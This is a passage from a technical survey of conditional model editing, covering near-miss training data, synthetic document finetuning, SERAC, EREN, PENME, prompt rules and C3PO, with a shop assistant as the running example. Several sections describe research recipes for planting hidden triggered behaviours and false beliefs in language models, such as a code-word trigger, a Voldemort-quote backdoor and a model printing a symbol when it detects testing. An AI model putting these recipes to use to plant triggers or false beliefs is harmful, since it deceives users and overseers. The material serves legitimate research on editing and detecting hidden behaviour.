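Training on examples where nothing should change predates the current generation of models. In *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, Gangadhar and Stratos (2024) trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on 10,000 false facts, such as "TextEdit, a product of Nintendo". For each fact they added 15 paraphrases and 20 unedited facts drawn at random from the benchmark's training data, for 360,000 training sentences in total. The table shows how often the model preferred the new answer where it should, and how often it kept the old answer on similar prompts, such as one about another Apple product.

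| Training data | New answer, edited prompts | New answer, paraphrases | Old answer, similar unedited prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| Edits only | 97.1% | 62.1% | 34.7% |
| Edits and paraphrases | 100.0% | 92.5% | 38.0% |
| Edits, paraphrases and unedited facts | 98.8% | 93.6% | 72.0% |

Adding paraphrases raised success on new wordings by 30 points, and adding unedited facts raised retention of old answers by 34 points. The paraphrases were only the original sentence with a few random words in front. That may be enough to teach a fact, but in the shop example it would never turn "damaged" into "in three pieces".

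Adding the unedited facts to the training set also lowered a measure of fluency from 551 to 352, against 622 for the original model. All the training examples were short factual statements, and none of them helped preserve the model's longer writing. Adding ordinary Wikipedia text brought fluency back to 609 but lowered the overall editing score by 1.7 points. The shop's out-of-scope examples should therefore include whole conversations like those its assistant has every day.

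On a second benchmark, the edited model's retention score was 35.6%, compared with 27.0% for the original model. This score counts correct answers rather than unchanged ones, so editing had evidently changed the model's answers to questions it was supposed to leave alone. When editing one fact at a time, Gangadhar and Stratos replaced the random facts with the 15 facts most similar to the edited one. They found that this helped, but they don't report figures comparing the two approaches.

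### Three recipes for near misses

Goel and colleagues used wrong codes as near misses. In one of their models, a message starting "Your SEP code is 432" followed by any three digits should bring up basketball, and a message with a different code should not. Each training step used one question with the right code, one with a wrong code and one with no code. The first had an ordinary supervised loss, and the other two had a KL penalty toward the original model:

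$$L = \tfrac{1}{7}\left(L_{\text{right}} + L_{\text{wrong}} + 5\,L_{\text{none}}\right).$$

In the shop example, these terms would be a damage report, a policy question and a question about delivery to Norway. Five sevenths of the weight goes to the inputs that are easiest to leave alone and only one seventh to the near miss, which may suit a three-digit code better than a condition that takes some reading to check. The trained models also tended to under-trigger. A single question with the right code often failed to bring out the topic clearly, but twenty did. The heavy weight on staying unchanged could be the cause, but the models were all trained with the same weight, so there is no way to tell.

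*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) used conditions closer to the shop's. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained to produce a Voldemort quote when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentioned the books. The training mixture was 90% ordinary instruction data, about 5% examples where the condition held and about 5% near misses with ordinary helpful replies. In a set of 6,000 examples, that would be 5,400, 300 and 300. Training continued until each model showed the behaviour reliably, which usually took a few hundred steps.

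Another of their rules required the model to favour redistribution only if the user claimed a federal job and also asked for a policy position. This suggests finding near misses systematically by making one part of the condition false at a time. For the shop, the near misses are a customer who reports an item that is late but intact, one who asks about damage without reporting any, and one whose box is damaged but whose lamp is fine.

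Haselhorst and colleagues say that the near misses sharpen the condition, but they offer this as a reason for the design, not as a result. The same is true of the wrong codes. Both recipes produced working conditional behaviour, but this doesn't show how much the near misses contributed.

*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used paired prompts to measure whether a model follows worked examples of a rule when the rule doesn't apply. Each prompt shows a few examples and then asks a question. In one pair, the first prompt's examples count letters normally. The second prompt's examples add one to every count, with a note that this is a private proposal nobody has adopted. Both prompts ask the same question, and the correct answer is 6 in both cases. A model that follows the examples regardless will answer 7 to the second prompt. The training set had 16,875 such groups, with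 33,419 variants in which the rule doesn't apply. A program rejected any variant whose misleading answer was the same as the correct one.

### How much the near misses contribute

Li and colleagues retrained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, with parts of the data missing. The first column below is the share of correct answers when the demonstrated rule does not apply, counting only answers that match one of the two rules. The second is accuracy on a standard test where the demonstrated rule applies.

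| Training | Rule does not apply | Rule applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 27.5% | 69.7% |
| Full recipe | 34.0% | 76.0% |
| Same examples, sampled separately instead of in pairs | 32.7% | 71.9% |
| No pairs of applicable and inapplicable cases | 31.1% | 73.1% |
| No pairs of two inapplicable cases | 26.2% | 74.4% |
| No inapplicable cases at all | 17.3% | 74.7% |

The last row is the most important. Training only on cases where the rule applies made the model score ten points worse on cases where it doesn't than it did with no training. Without counterexamples, the model had learned to follow demonstrated rules more readily everywhere. Including inapplicable cases improved the score by almost 17 points. Presenting them in matched pairs added little over one point in the first column, but about four in the second.

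Li and colleagues interpret the drop to 26.2% as evidence that a model needs several versions of each near miss. That is plausible, but having fewer near misses might be enough to explain the drop. Removing those pairs also removed most of the near misses, and according to the published weights, inapplicable cases fell from roughly 40% of the training loss to around 5%.

Nobody has established the right proportion of inapplicable examples either. Li and colleagues tried making 20%, 40% and 60% of the training units inapplicable on the smaller Qwen3-4B. The first measure was 28.8%, 27.4% and 34.7%, and the second was 67.9%, 73.1% and 62.9%. The model showed the most restraint at 60%, but its score where the rule did apply was ten points lower than at 40%. Neither measure rises or falls steadily with the proportion, and these look like single runs. Even with the full recipe, the 8-billion-weight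 model still followed the wrong rule in about two thirds of the answers counted.

*Speak When You See It* (2026) provides a second measurement, from assistants that watch someone carry out a task on video, confirm each finished step and raise an alarm at a mistake. After fine-tuning without paired negatives, false alarms affected 48% of the steps in which nothing had gone wrong. Adding negatives that contained no mistake cut this to 25%, and on one benchmark raised accuracy in recognising completed steps from 26.5% to 43.3%. Resampling the existing data to change the balance of answers did not have the same effect, so the gain came from what the new examples contained and not just from having more cases where the right response was to stay quiet.

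This experiment is closer to the shop's problem than the letter-counting one, because the model learns a condition during training instead of reading it in the prompt. Still, neither experiment involves editing a text assistant's replies to customers. There is good reason to expect near misses to help the shop, but no reliable estimate of how much they would help or how many the shop needs.

### Why a warning is a bad negative example

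A developer could make negatives by showing the mistake and labelling it, as in "Do not do this: the customer asks about the returns policy and the assistant asks for a photo." Enkhbayar (2025) tested this kind of data on Llama-3.2-3B in *Learning from Negative Examples*, with insecure code as the thing to avoid.

| Fine-tuning data | Outputs with insecure code |
| --- | --- |
| None | 16.7% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
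| The same kind of code under warnings such as "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% |
| Prose about the weaknesses, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references in stories or news | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The warnings gave almost no protection, and every output from the model trained on them included the warning text. Next-token training alone is enough to explain this, because the training text contained a warning followed by bad code, and training made that whole sequence more probable.

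These rates look like counts out of 30, so the gap between 83.3% and 76.7% would be two outputs, as would the drop below the starting point with secure examples. Those differences are too small to show that warnings have no effect or that secure examples lower the rate. The jump from 16.7% to 76.7% is much too large to be explained by chance. But all the rates come from one small model and one subject, and a larger model might make more use of the warning.

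For the shop, a negative example should show the correct reply to a near miss. The developer pairs the policy question with the reply the assistant should give, and keeps the mistaken photo request out of the text the model learns to produce. If a customer's message quotes such a request, the developer can leave the message out of the loss and train only on the reply.

Preference training is an exception, because the loss lowers the probability of the rejected answer relative to the chosen one. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to print § when it recognised that someone was testing it. Some of their rejected answers made the mistakes they wanted to prevent, omitting § in a test or printing it in an ordinary conversation. Likewise, the shop could use a reply that asks for a photo as the rejected answer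 to a policy question.

### Teaching a rule through documents

All of these methods show the model how to reply. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) instead trains it on many generated articles, manuals and reports that treat a chosen statement as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, for example that bakers bake cakes at 450°F. The usual pipeline has six steps:

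1. Write a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the statement is true, with its background and consequences.
2. Extract the key facts from it.
3. For each fact, have a model list types of document that might mention it, such as a news article or a textbook, and then ideas for specific documents of each type.
4. Generate the documents, then have a model criticise and revise each one.
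5. Put a fixed tag in front of every document, leave the tag out of the loss, and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
6. Train the model to predict all the remaining text, as in its original training.

For each fact, Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. Later projects are larger. One corpus in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) has about 56,000 documents and 200 million tokens, or about 3,600 tokens per document. The paper's pipeline filters and resamples both the document types and the ideas to keep them diverse.

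The method also works for conditional rules. Donnelly and colleagues first taught their § rule this way, using documents about an invented company whose models print § when they believe they are being tested. They began with 11 facts, 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type, for a total of 33,000 ideas. From these they generated 164,470 documents, or about five per idea.

Slocum and colleagues varied the documents to find out what makes them effective. They started from a deliberately poor set, with contradictions, vague references to the fact and unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and had Claude repair one kind of fault at a time. Making the documents agree with the universe context and state the fact more directly both helped a great deal. Making them more realistic helped much less. It did not matter whether the people and institutions in them were famous, invented or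 absent. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the effect on some tests.

One round of revision improved the results, but a second had no effect or made them slightly worse. It usually took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents for the belief to appear. With the corpus fixed at 40,000 documents, using more distinct generation prompts barely changed the answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on questions that depended on the fact indirectly. To vary the documents further, *Tracing Subliminal Learning* specifies in each request where the target content should appear and how much to say about it.

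These experiments taught facts, so their findings may not fully apply to rules. The documents presumably also need to agree on which cases the rule covers. If half the shop's documents count a crushed box as a damaged item and half don't, the model has no single rule to learn. The documents can also give the reason for the rule, such as that the shop needs a photo to claim money back from the courier. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which examples that explained why a response was right worked better than examples that only showed the response. A reason might especially help with near misses, because it implies that the shop doesn't need a photo when there is no damage to claim for.

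SDF can also cause false activation. Models that Slocum and colleagues trained on the documents alone brought up the implanted fact when answering distantly related questions. Adding the web pages reduced this and adding the tag reduced it further, but the models still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than before training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a variant that makes the belief conditional. Each training document follows a system prompt that states its fact, and the loss covers only the document. This took 200 to 500 documents per fact after filtering for coherence and topic, compared with 10,000 for each ordinary SDF model in the same study. Facts in the prompt influenced the trained model more than they influenced the original model, but the trained model abandoned them more easily when argued with than an ordinary SDF model did.

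## Keeping the edit outside the weights: gates, retrieval and prompts

A shop that changes its rules every month may not want to generate examples and train an adapter each time. It could instead train one general system that takes each rule as a line of text, or write the rule into the prompt of a model that already follows instructions. The shop can then add, reword or delete a rule without changing any weights. The system still has to determine whether a rule applies, for example whether a customer is reporting damage, and many of the errors in these systems come from that decision.

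### SERAC: an edit store, a gate and an answering model

SERAC, which Mitchell and colleagues built in 2022, adds three parts to an unchanged model. The edit store holds each edit as text, using about 3 kilobytes per edit. An edit can be a question with its new answer, or a description such as "Topic: bananas, Sentiment: negative". The gate estimates the probability that an input is in scope for a stored edit. When an edit applies, the answering model, which can be much smaller than the original, generates the reply from the edit and the input. With the banana edit in the store, a chatbot whose earlier replies had been enthusiastic about bananas replied that they were too sweet.

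For an input $x$, the gate computes $g(z,x)$ for every stored edit $z$ and picks the edit $z^*$ with the highest value. If $f$ is the original model and $h$ the answering model, then

$$\text{reply} = \begin{cases} h(z^*,x) & \text{if } g(z^*,x) \ge 0.5,\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

SERAC's gate selects one of the two answers, whereas the patch system of Murty and colleagues blended them. When the gate is closed, the original model alone produces the reply, so SERAC can fail an invariance test only if the gate opens by mistake.

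To train the gate, the researchers pair each edit with an in-scope input and an out-of-scope input, and minimise

$$-\log g(z,x_{\text{in}}) - \log\big(1-g(z,x_{\text{out}})\big).$$

If the gate outputs 0.90 for an in-scope input and 0.60 for an out-of-scope input, the loss is 1.02. Lowering the second value to 0.10 reduces the loss to 0.21. The target is 1 for in-scope inputs and 0 for out-of-scope inputs, which suits a fixed cut-off at 0.5 better than the patch gate's objective did. The answering model trains separately, on in-scope inputs with their correct answers.

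The gate has two versions. The fast one encodes the edit and the input as separate vectors and sets $g = e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between them. It opens when $g$ is above 0.5, which means $d$ is below about 0.83. The slower one processes both texts together. The table shows the gate's accuracy on two tasks.

| Kind of input | Question answering | Fact-checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-scope, easy | 98.5% | 90.9% (easy and hard together) |
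| In-scope, hard | 85.5% | |
| Near-scope | 96.7% | 70.6% |
| Out-of-scope | 99.6% | 99.3% |

The answering model got 98.7% of the hard in-scope questions right, so the gate was the weaker part. Fact-checking was difficult because many claims differ only in a number, such as 105,000 deaths and 111,000 deaths, and encoding each sentence as a single vector hardly captures the difference. In one comparison, the fast gate let through changes to 24.7% of the answers that should have stayed the same. Reading both texts together cut this to 7.4%.

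Suppose a shop receives 10,000 messages, of which 200 report damage, 1,000 are near-scope and 8,800 are unrelated. With the question-answering rates, if we count every damage report as hard, the gate opens correctly 171 times and wrongly 68 times. With the fact-checking rates, it opens correctly 182 times and wrongly 356 times, mostly on near-scope messages.

### How the gate learns a shortcut

What a gate learns depends on its negative examples. If the in-scope inputs all name the subject of the edit and the out-of-scope ones almost never do, the gate can tell them apart by the name alone, and training doesn't require it to use the rest of the question.

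A gate can get even near-scope examples right by checking only the subject's name. In an example from Mitchell and colleagues, the edit is about what type of submarine the USS Lawrence was, and the near-scope input asks the same question about the USS Sumner. The gate can tell the two apart by the ship's name alone.

In *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote near misses of the opposite kind, which keep the subject and change the question. For the edit "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook", a question about a neighbouring subject might be "Who runs Microsoft?", and one about the same subject might be "Where is Apple's head office?" The table shows how often each system kept the original model's answer after 1,024 edits.

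| System | Neighbouring subject | Same subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SERAC | 89.3% | 33.1% |
| SERAC with added negatives | 89.4% | 63.4% |
| Stored facts in the prompt, one step | 13.7% | 25.1% |
| EREN | 97.0% | 95.9% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the 56-point gap between the two columns to SERAC's gate relying on the subject, which is the most likely explanation. The test was also hard for SERAC because it had trained on a different set of questions, and Mitchell and colleagues had mostly used ten edits at a time. Those handicaps apply to both columns, so they don't explain the gap.

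The added negatives were inputs that an automatic search found to be similar to the edit. They nearly doubled the same-subject score, to 63.4%. Across all questions, they raised the share of old answers kept from 51.4% to 75.3% and lowered success on in-scope questions from 96.9% to 93.9%. The same-subject score may not have risen further because a search for similar text presumably returns many questions that resemble the edit without sharing its subject. Someone who already suspects a shortcut can write negatives that target it, as the shop did for the word "damaged".

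SERAC's answering model had also learned to respond to yes-or-no questions with the edited fact. After an edit stating that the UK prime minister is Boris Johnson, it answered "Is it true that Boris Johnson is the Prime Minister of the UK?" with "Boris Johnson". SERAC failed all 512 questions of this kind, while EREN answered all of them correctly. The correct answer was always "yes", so a system that said yes to everything would also have scored 100%, although the unedited model scored only 9.4%.

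### EREN: checking the notes before answering

EREN, the system that Chen and colleagues propose, has no trained gate. It stores each edit as a sentence in a notebook and handles a question in three steps:

1. A search tool picks the five notes closest to the question.
2. The model reads the notes and the question, with an instruction to reply with a special marker if the notes don't contain the answer.
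3. If the model returns the marker, it answers the question again without any notes. Otherwise it answers from the notes.

This turns the gate's decision into a reading-comprehension question with an "unanswerable" option, a kind of task that instruction-tuned models have already been trained on. The base model was FLAN-T5-XL, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. The same model without that training scored only about half as high overall, mostly because it changed answers it should have kept.

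EREN preserves old answers by checking whether the notes apply. It got 96.9% of in-scope questions right and kept 96.8% of its old answers. Without this check, the same model with the notes in its prompt got 98.4% of in-scope questions right but kept only 24.5% of its old answers.

The researchers checked 128 of the benchmark's examples by hand and found that 36.9% of the original out-of-scope labels were wrong, so they filtered the data with pretrained models. This may also have removed questions that are difficult for such models. EREN scored lower, at 81.5% and 79.6%, on fact-checking data filtered the same way.

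EREN can also combine notes, which SERAC cannot, because SERAC retrieves only one edit per input. On questions that need facts from several notes, retrieving more notes raised accuracy from 38.9% to 70.7%, but the share of old answers the model kept fell from 95.7% to 89.1%. Each extra note is another one the model might mistake for relevant.

### Why shared words make unrelated prompts look close

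Another kind of gate needs less computation because it uses vectors that the original model already computes for each prompt. The system stores one vector per edit and applies the edit when a new prompt's vector lies within some distance of it. This works only if paraphrases are closer to the edit than unrelated prompts are, and often they aren't.

An edit to the prompt "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" should also apply to "Pittsburgh is a twin city of", but not to "The twin city of Portsmouth is". Yet the Portsmouth prompt's representation can be closer to that of the edited prompt, because the two prompts differ by only one word. Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2025) call this lexical bias in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*. It happens partly because a single vector represents the whole prompt. If that vector is an average over the words, replacing one word in six changes it only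 a little, even when that word is the subject.

Each of 500 test cases contained an edit, a paraphrase of it and an irrelevant prompt. The irrelevant prompt was closer to the edit than the paraphrase was in 46% of cases for T5-small, 11% for Llama-2-7b and 10% for GPT2-XL. In a sample of these cases, the paraphrases shared about as many words with the edit as the irrelevant prompts did, so word order and sentence pattern probably matter too.

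Their system, PENME, adds a small two-layer network that maps the model's vectors into a new space with better distances. Its training is contrastive, which means that it pulls some pairs together and pushes others apart. If $d$ is the distance from the edit to another prompt in the new space and $m$ is a chosen margin, the loss is

$$L = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}d^2 & \text{for a paraphrase,}\\ \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\,m-d)^2 & \text{for an irrelevant prompt or another edit.}\end{cases}$$

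With a margin of 1, a paraphrase at distance 0.8 has a loss of 0.32, and moving it closer reduces that loss. An irrelevant prompt at distance 0.3 has a loss of 0.245, which falls as the prompt moves away and reaches zero at distance 1. After training, irrelevant prompts were closer than paraphrases in 6.4% of cases for T5-small, 2.8% for GPT2-XL and none for Llama-2-7b.

Each edit also needs its own threshold. PENME sets it at the distance of the farthest training paraphrase plus a small allowance, because new paraphrases tend to lie farther out than those in training. New irrelevant prompts tend to lie closer in than those in training, so a larger allowance catches more paraphrases but also more irrelevant prompts.

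With 2,000 edits in Llama-2-7b, PENME gave the new answer on 90.6% of paraphrases and kept the old one on 86.9% of irrelevant prompts. GRACE, an earlier method with stored vectors, kept 99.7% of old answers but recognised only 0.2% of paraphrases because of its tight threshold. The comparison with SERAC is less reliable because, in the published results for T5-small, SERAC has the same four figures on both benchmarks and plain fine-tuning has those four figures too, which looks like a copying error.

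PENME separated the Llama test cases perfectly but still changed 13% of the answers it should have left alone. This can happen because the separation test compares an irrelevant prompt only with its own edit, while in a store of 2,000 edits the prompt can fall within the threshold of any of them. Rizwan and colleagues found errors of this kind when the nearest edit had a wide threshold.

These figures come from a network tested on the same edits it was trained on. The researchers also trained a network on 2,000 other edits, froze it and then added new edits, as a company using the method would want to do. On new edits from the same benchmark, the results for Llama-2-7b were 81.8% on paraphrases and 87.1% on irrelevant prompts. On a different benchmark they were 79.2% and 71.6%, compared with 96.6% and 98.7% for a network trained on that benchmark's own edits, so most of the loss came from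 unfamiliar kinds of text.

### Similar text or a true condition

Even with good distances, a similarity search can miss a rule that applies, as with the mug in three pieces. Sun and colleagues therefore ask a language model about each stored rule separately: "Does the input satisfy the condition of this rule?" The model that writes the reply receives only the actions of the matching rules, so it can't recheck their conditions.

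Selecting rules with the judge fixed 73 of the 107 biased Wikipedia sentences, compared with 65 for the best similarity search and 68 with all 131 rules in the prompt. The judge let through an average of 21 rules per sentence, which seems high and may mean that it accepts rules too readily.

A similarity search can also retrieve entries that don't apply. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) describes a message about being exhausted and crying at a desk with nobody noticing. A moderation model without retrieved examples treated this as ordinary sadness. When retrieval added earlier cases of mental-health risk with similar cues, such as loneliness, the model overrated the danger. The paper attributes such errors to stored entries whose conditions are too broad or don't specify when the entry should not apply.

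### One model that takes new facts from a tag

A different approach is to train the model to accept edits from its prompt. The prompt-conditioned form of SDF from the previous section does this for facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B this way, with each fact in a tag, so that a user can later write a new fact in the tag without further training.

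The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers that treat the fact as true and never mention the tag. On simple questions about facts that were not in training but came from the same generator, the original model scored 0.09. Training on 100 facts raised this to 0.65, and training on 10,000 raised it to 0.86, so 100 facts were enough for most of the gain. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate was about 0.16 after 100 facts and about 0.6 after 4,000, so variety in training matters more when the new facts look unfamiliar.

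When trained on documents alone, the model drifted from its usual behaviour, mentioned the tag unprompted, and endorsed false facts at a rate of 0.56 even with no tag in the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger therefore added ordinary requests with the original model's answers. Some of these requests had no tag, some had an empty tag, and some had a tag containing a fact unrelated to the request. The examples with empty tags train the model not to answer differently just because a tag is present. Those with unrelated facts are near misses, because the tag contains a fact that the model should ignore. Sutradhar and Roger also included documents about true facts, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign that something false follows. The chat examples made up only 5.6% of the training data.

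The learning rate also mattered. With the fact in the tag, three learning rates produced the same belief after 64 steps, so a developer who measured only the hit rate would have had no reason to prefer one of them. Without the tag, belief stayed at the untrained level only at the lowest rate.

Conditioning on the prompt did less damage than ordinary SDF to the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. The researchers asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real or fictional. The average probability of "real" was 0.008 for the original model, 0.343 for models trained with ordinary SDF on a single fact, and 0.116 for the prompt-conditioned model.

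Its weakness compared with ordinary SDF is that it gives way more often when users push back. In one test, a user asks whether the fact is accurate, says that reliable sources contradict it, and then demands a correction. The prompt-conditioned model still asserted the fact at the end of 47% of these conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. A customer who insists that the shop never asks for photos might therefore talk the assistant out of a rule that it gets only from a tag.

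A further stage of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the tag. The belief rate counts almost exactly this behavior, so the higher rates after that stage may partly reflect a model that has learned not to mention where the fact came from. For an ordinary edit, it matters less whether the model believes the fact or only complies. Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, acted on about 90% of new facts after training on 1,000 or more, but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. A shop could accept that if the assistant asked for photos and kept its remarks about the tag out of the reply. However, the experiments covered facts, not rules of the form "if a customer reports damage, ask for a photo".

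### How selective a plain prompt is

The simplest option is to write the rule in the prompt of a current model, without any training. Error rates for this approach vary widely across recent tests, and much of the variation seems to depend on whether the prompt states the condition.

In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a user's stored preferences, such as a humorous tone or frequent emojis, and asked them to write formal messages to recipients such as a tax official or a bank. Human annotators had decided which preferences suited each message. Bold type might be fine in a letter to the tax office, but jokes would not. The table shows how often four leading models of early 2026 applied a preference, with the standard prompt and with an added instruction to use preferences only where appropriate.

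| Model | Suitable, standard prompt | Unsuitable, standard prompt | Suitable, added instruction | Unsuitable, added instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7% | 86.5% | 84.9% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 61.2% | 84.8% | 40.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87.9% | 53.0% | 84.8% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3% | 41.0% | 86.6% | 21.5% |

With the standard prompt, Gemini 3 Pro hardly distinguished between the two cases. The stored preferences had no conditions attached, so this prompt tested whether a model would supply a condition that nobody had written down. Adding one general instruction cut Gemini's false activations by 74 points and its hit rate by only 4. The model that Yoon and colleagues used as a judge agreed with people on 88.67% of a sample, so some of the 13% or 14% false-activation rate that remained may be the judge's error. In two model families, switching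 on step-by-step reasoning raised suitable and unsuitable use together, so it did not make those models more selective.

Error rates are much lower when the prompt spells the condition out. *ContextAdapt* (2026) tested models on professional rules with documented exceptions. In 3.5% of the relevant responses, models missed an exception that applied, and in 1.3% they used one whose conditions were not met. Thavarasa and Sukumar put eight worked examples in the prompt, and in 93% to 100% of cases the small models they studied followed rules about whether a number exceeds 5.

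Even an explicit condition can be unclear at its boundary. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested small models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The prompt contained a rule, such as classifying the patient as an immediate case if "the note mentions the code word 'saffron' anywhere". Models with 3 billion weights or more complied in 85% to 96% of all cases, but the rule applied in most of those cases, so the overall figure is a poor measure of whether the models ignore the rule when it doesn't apply. The same models correctly ignored decoy code words and near-synonyms 91% to 100% of the time. When the code word was "velvet" and the note contained "velvetwood", they were right only 28% to 31% of the time. This is partly due to the rule's wording, since "velvetwood" contains "velvet" and the rule covers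 mentions "anywhere" in the note.

A second experiment by Delaunay suggests that a condition works better when it names the cases it excludes. When asked whether a patient needed "immediate care", the models of that size answered yes for all the life-threatening cases and also for 72% to 100% of the urgent ones. Delaunay then asked whether the patient needed life-saving resuscitation rather than urgent or non-urgent care. The models no longer answered yes for any urgent cases, and accuracy rose by 15 to 25 points. The shop's rule could likewise read "If the customer reports that an item in their order is damaged, and is not just asking about damage or describing damaged packaging, ask for a photo."

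### Reversibility, cost and errors of the gate

As with the patch library, the shop can withdraw an edit in any of these designs by deleting a stored entry or a line of the prompt. With SERAC, the order of edits also doesn't matter, because the store is only a list. With the fact-tag model, deleting the fact removes that edit, but the training that taught the model to rely on the tag remains in its weights.

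The designs differ more in the computation and access they need. SERAC's fast gate raised the time for one question from 87 to 92 milliseconds when no edit applied. When an edit did apply, the time fell to 31 milliseconds, because the answering model was smaller than the original. The gate that reads both texts together raised the time for a fact check from 7 to 19 milliseconds. SERAC also needs example edits to train on. EREN needs no training, but it may call the large model twice per question. Judging rules one at a time takes 131 calls per sentence for 131 rules, which is hard to justify for five extra corrections in 107 sentences. PENME adds very little computation but needs the model's internal vectors, so it can't be used with a model that the shop can reach only through a company's interface. A plain prompt only adds text to each request.

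A separate gate makes testing much easier because the system can record each time the gate opens. The shop can then measure false activations directly, without judging whether two free-form replies differ in a way that matters. By contrast, the model reads a rule in a plain prompt with every message, so the rule might change the tone of a reply about delivery to Norway even when the reply doesn't ask for a photo.

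The disadvantage of a gate is that the model cannot correct its errors. If the gate stays shut on a damage report, the model never receives the rule. The risk of a wrong opening also grows with the number of entries in the store. If each of 500 entries had an independent 0.1% chance of opening wrongly on a message, about 39% of messages would trigger at least one.

For one rule or a handful, it is sensible to start with a plain prompt that includes explicit exclusions, and to measure how often it misfires on the near-scope messages from the previous section. If the rate is too high, the shop can ask a model in a separate call whether the condition holds, and add the rule to the prompt only when the answer is yes. This combines EREN's check with an ordinary instruction. When the answer is no, the assistant gets the same prompt it got before the rule existed.

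## Training the edit into the weights

A rule in the prompt adds computation to every message, and the prompt gets longer as the shop adds rules. If the assistant already follows the photo rule fairly well from its prompt, the shop can train it to behave the same way without the prompt.

### Context distillation

Context distillation takes three steps. The developer collects customer messages, samples replies from the assistant with the rule in its prompt, and then fine-tunes the assistant to give those replies without the rule. If $x$ is a message, $z$ the rule, $\pi_0$ the original model and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, the loss is

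$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x, z)} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The reply $y$ comes from a model that had the rule, but $\pi_\theta$ receives only the message. Goel and colleagues generated their training answers this way. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) recommends using many different queries rather than one. It considers standing instructions, such as safety prompts, especially good candidates for the method because they otherwise stay in the prompt for as long as the product runs.

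This loss averages only over the messages in the training set, so it does not limit the behaviour on other messages. If the training messages are all damage reports, an assistant that asks everyone for a photo can have the same loss as one that asks only customers with damaged items. Adding policy questions helps only if their target replies are right. If the assistant wrongly asks for a photo in reply to 15% of policy questions when the rule is in its prompt, context distillation will teach it those mistakes too. This is another reason to take the near-scope targets from the unedited assistant.

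Some recent systems avoid the problem by leaving a short label in the prompt. *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) trains an adapter on synthetic examples of a written skill, using only inputs meant to be ones that "would naturally trigger this skill". The adapter then receives the skill's name along with each input. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) replaces a long policy with an identifier, which a routing system would supply when the policy is relevant. In both designs, the weights store what the rule says to do, but something outside them still has to check whether the rule applies.

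### C3PO: three sets of data from one sentence

To train the condition in as well, Stephan and colleagues developed C3PO, short for Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization. It starts from a single sentence of feedback, such as the instruction to answer specific Python questions with only code, and builds the training data in five steps:

1. GPT-4 lists categories slightly broader than the feedback's topic, such as "Data structures in various languages".
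2. For each category, it writes in-scope prompts, such as "How can I implement backprop in Python?", and near-scope prompts, such as "What good C++ libraries are there for trees?"
3. A public instruction dataset supplies out-of-scope prompts, such as "When did the Haitian revolution begin?"
4. The original model answers every prompt without the feedback.
5. For in-scope prompts only, the original model also revises its answer to follow the feedback.

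The broader categories matter because a category of only Python coding questions would contain no near misses. GPT-4 also has to check its near-scope prompts and correct any that fall within the topic. In the worked example it is given, the topic to avoid is the quality of Airbus planes. The first draft includes a news story about an Airbus crash caused by a quality fault, and the revision changes the plane to a Boeing.

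Training then minimises the sum of three terms:

$$L_{\text{C3PO}} = L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{in-scope}) + 0.2\,L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{out-of-scope}) + 0.1\,L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{near-scope}).$$

The DPO term uses the revised answer as chosen and the original as rejected, so it favours bare code over code with explanations. The other two terms are ordinary supervised losses on the original model's answers, and they preserve its usual replies about the Haitian revolution and C++ libraries.

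Both weights had to be above zero, and the results were more sensitive to the near-scope weight. Raising it beyond 0.1 sharply reduced adherence to the feedback and barely reduced false activation. Near-scope prompts resemble in-scope ones, so training the model to keep its old answers on near-scope prompts probably also brings them back on in-scope prompts.

The preference term can also exaggerate the change. For a given prompt, let $\pi^+(y)$ be the probability of an answer when the original model revises its work and $\pi^-(y)$ the probability when it answers normally. Stephan and colleagues show that the best possible model under the DPO loss gives each answer a probability proportional to

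$$\frac{\pi^+(y)^{1/\beta}}{\pi^-(y)^{(1-\beta)/\beta}}.$$

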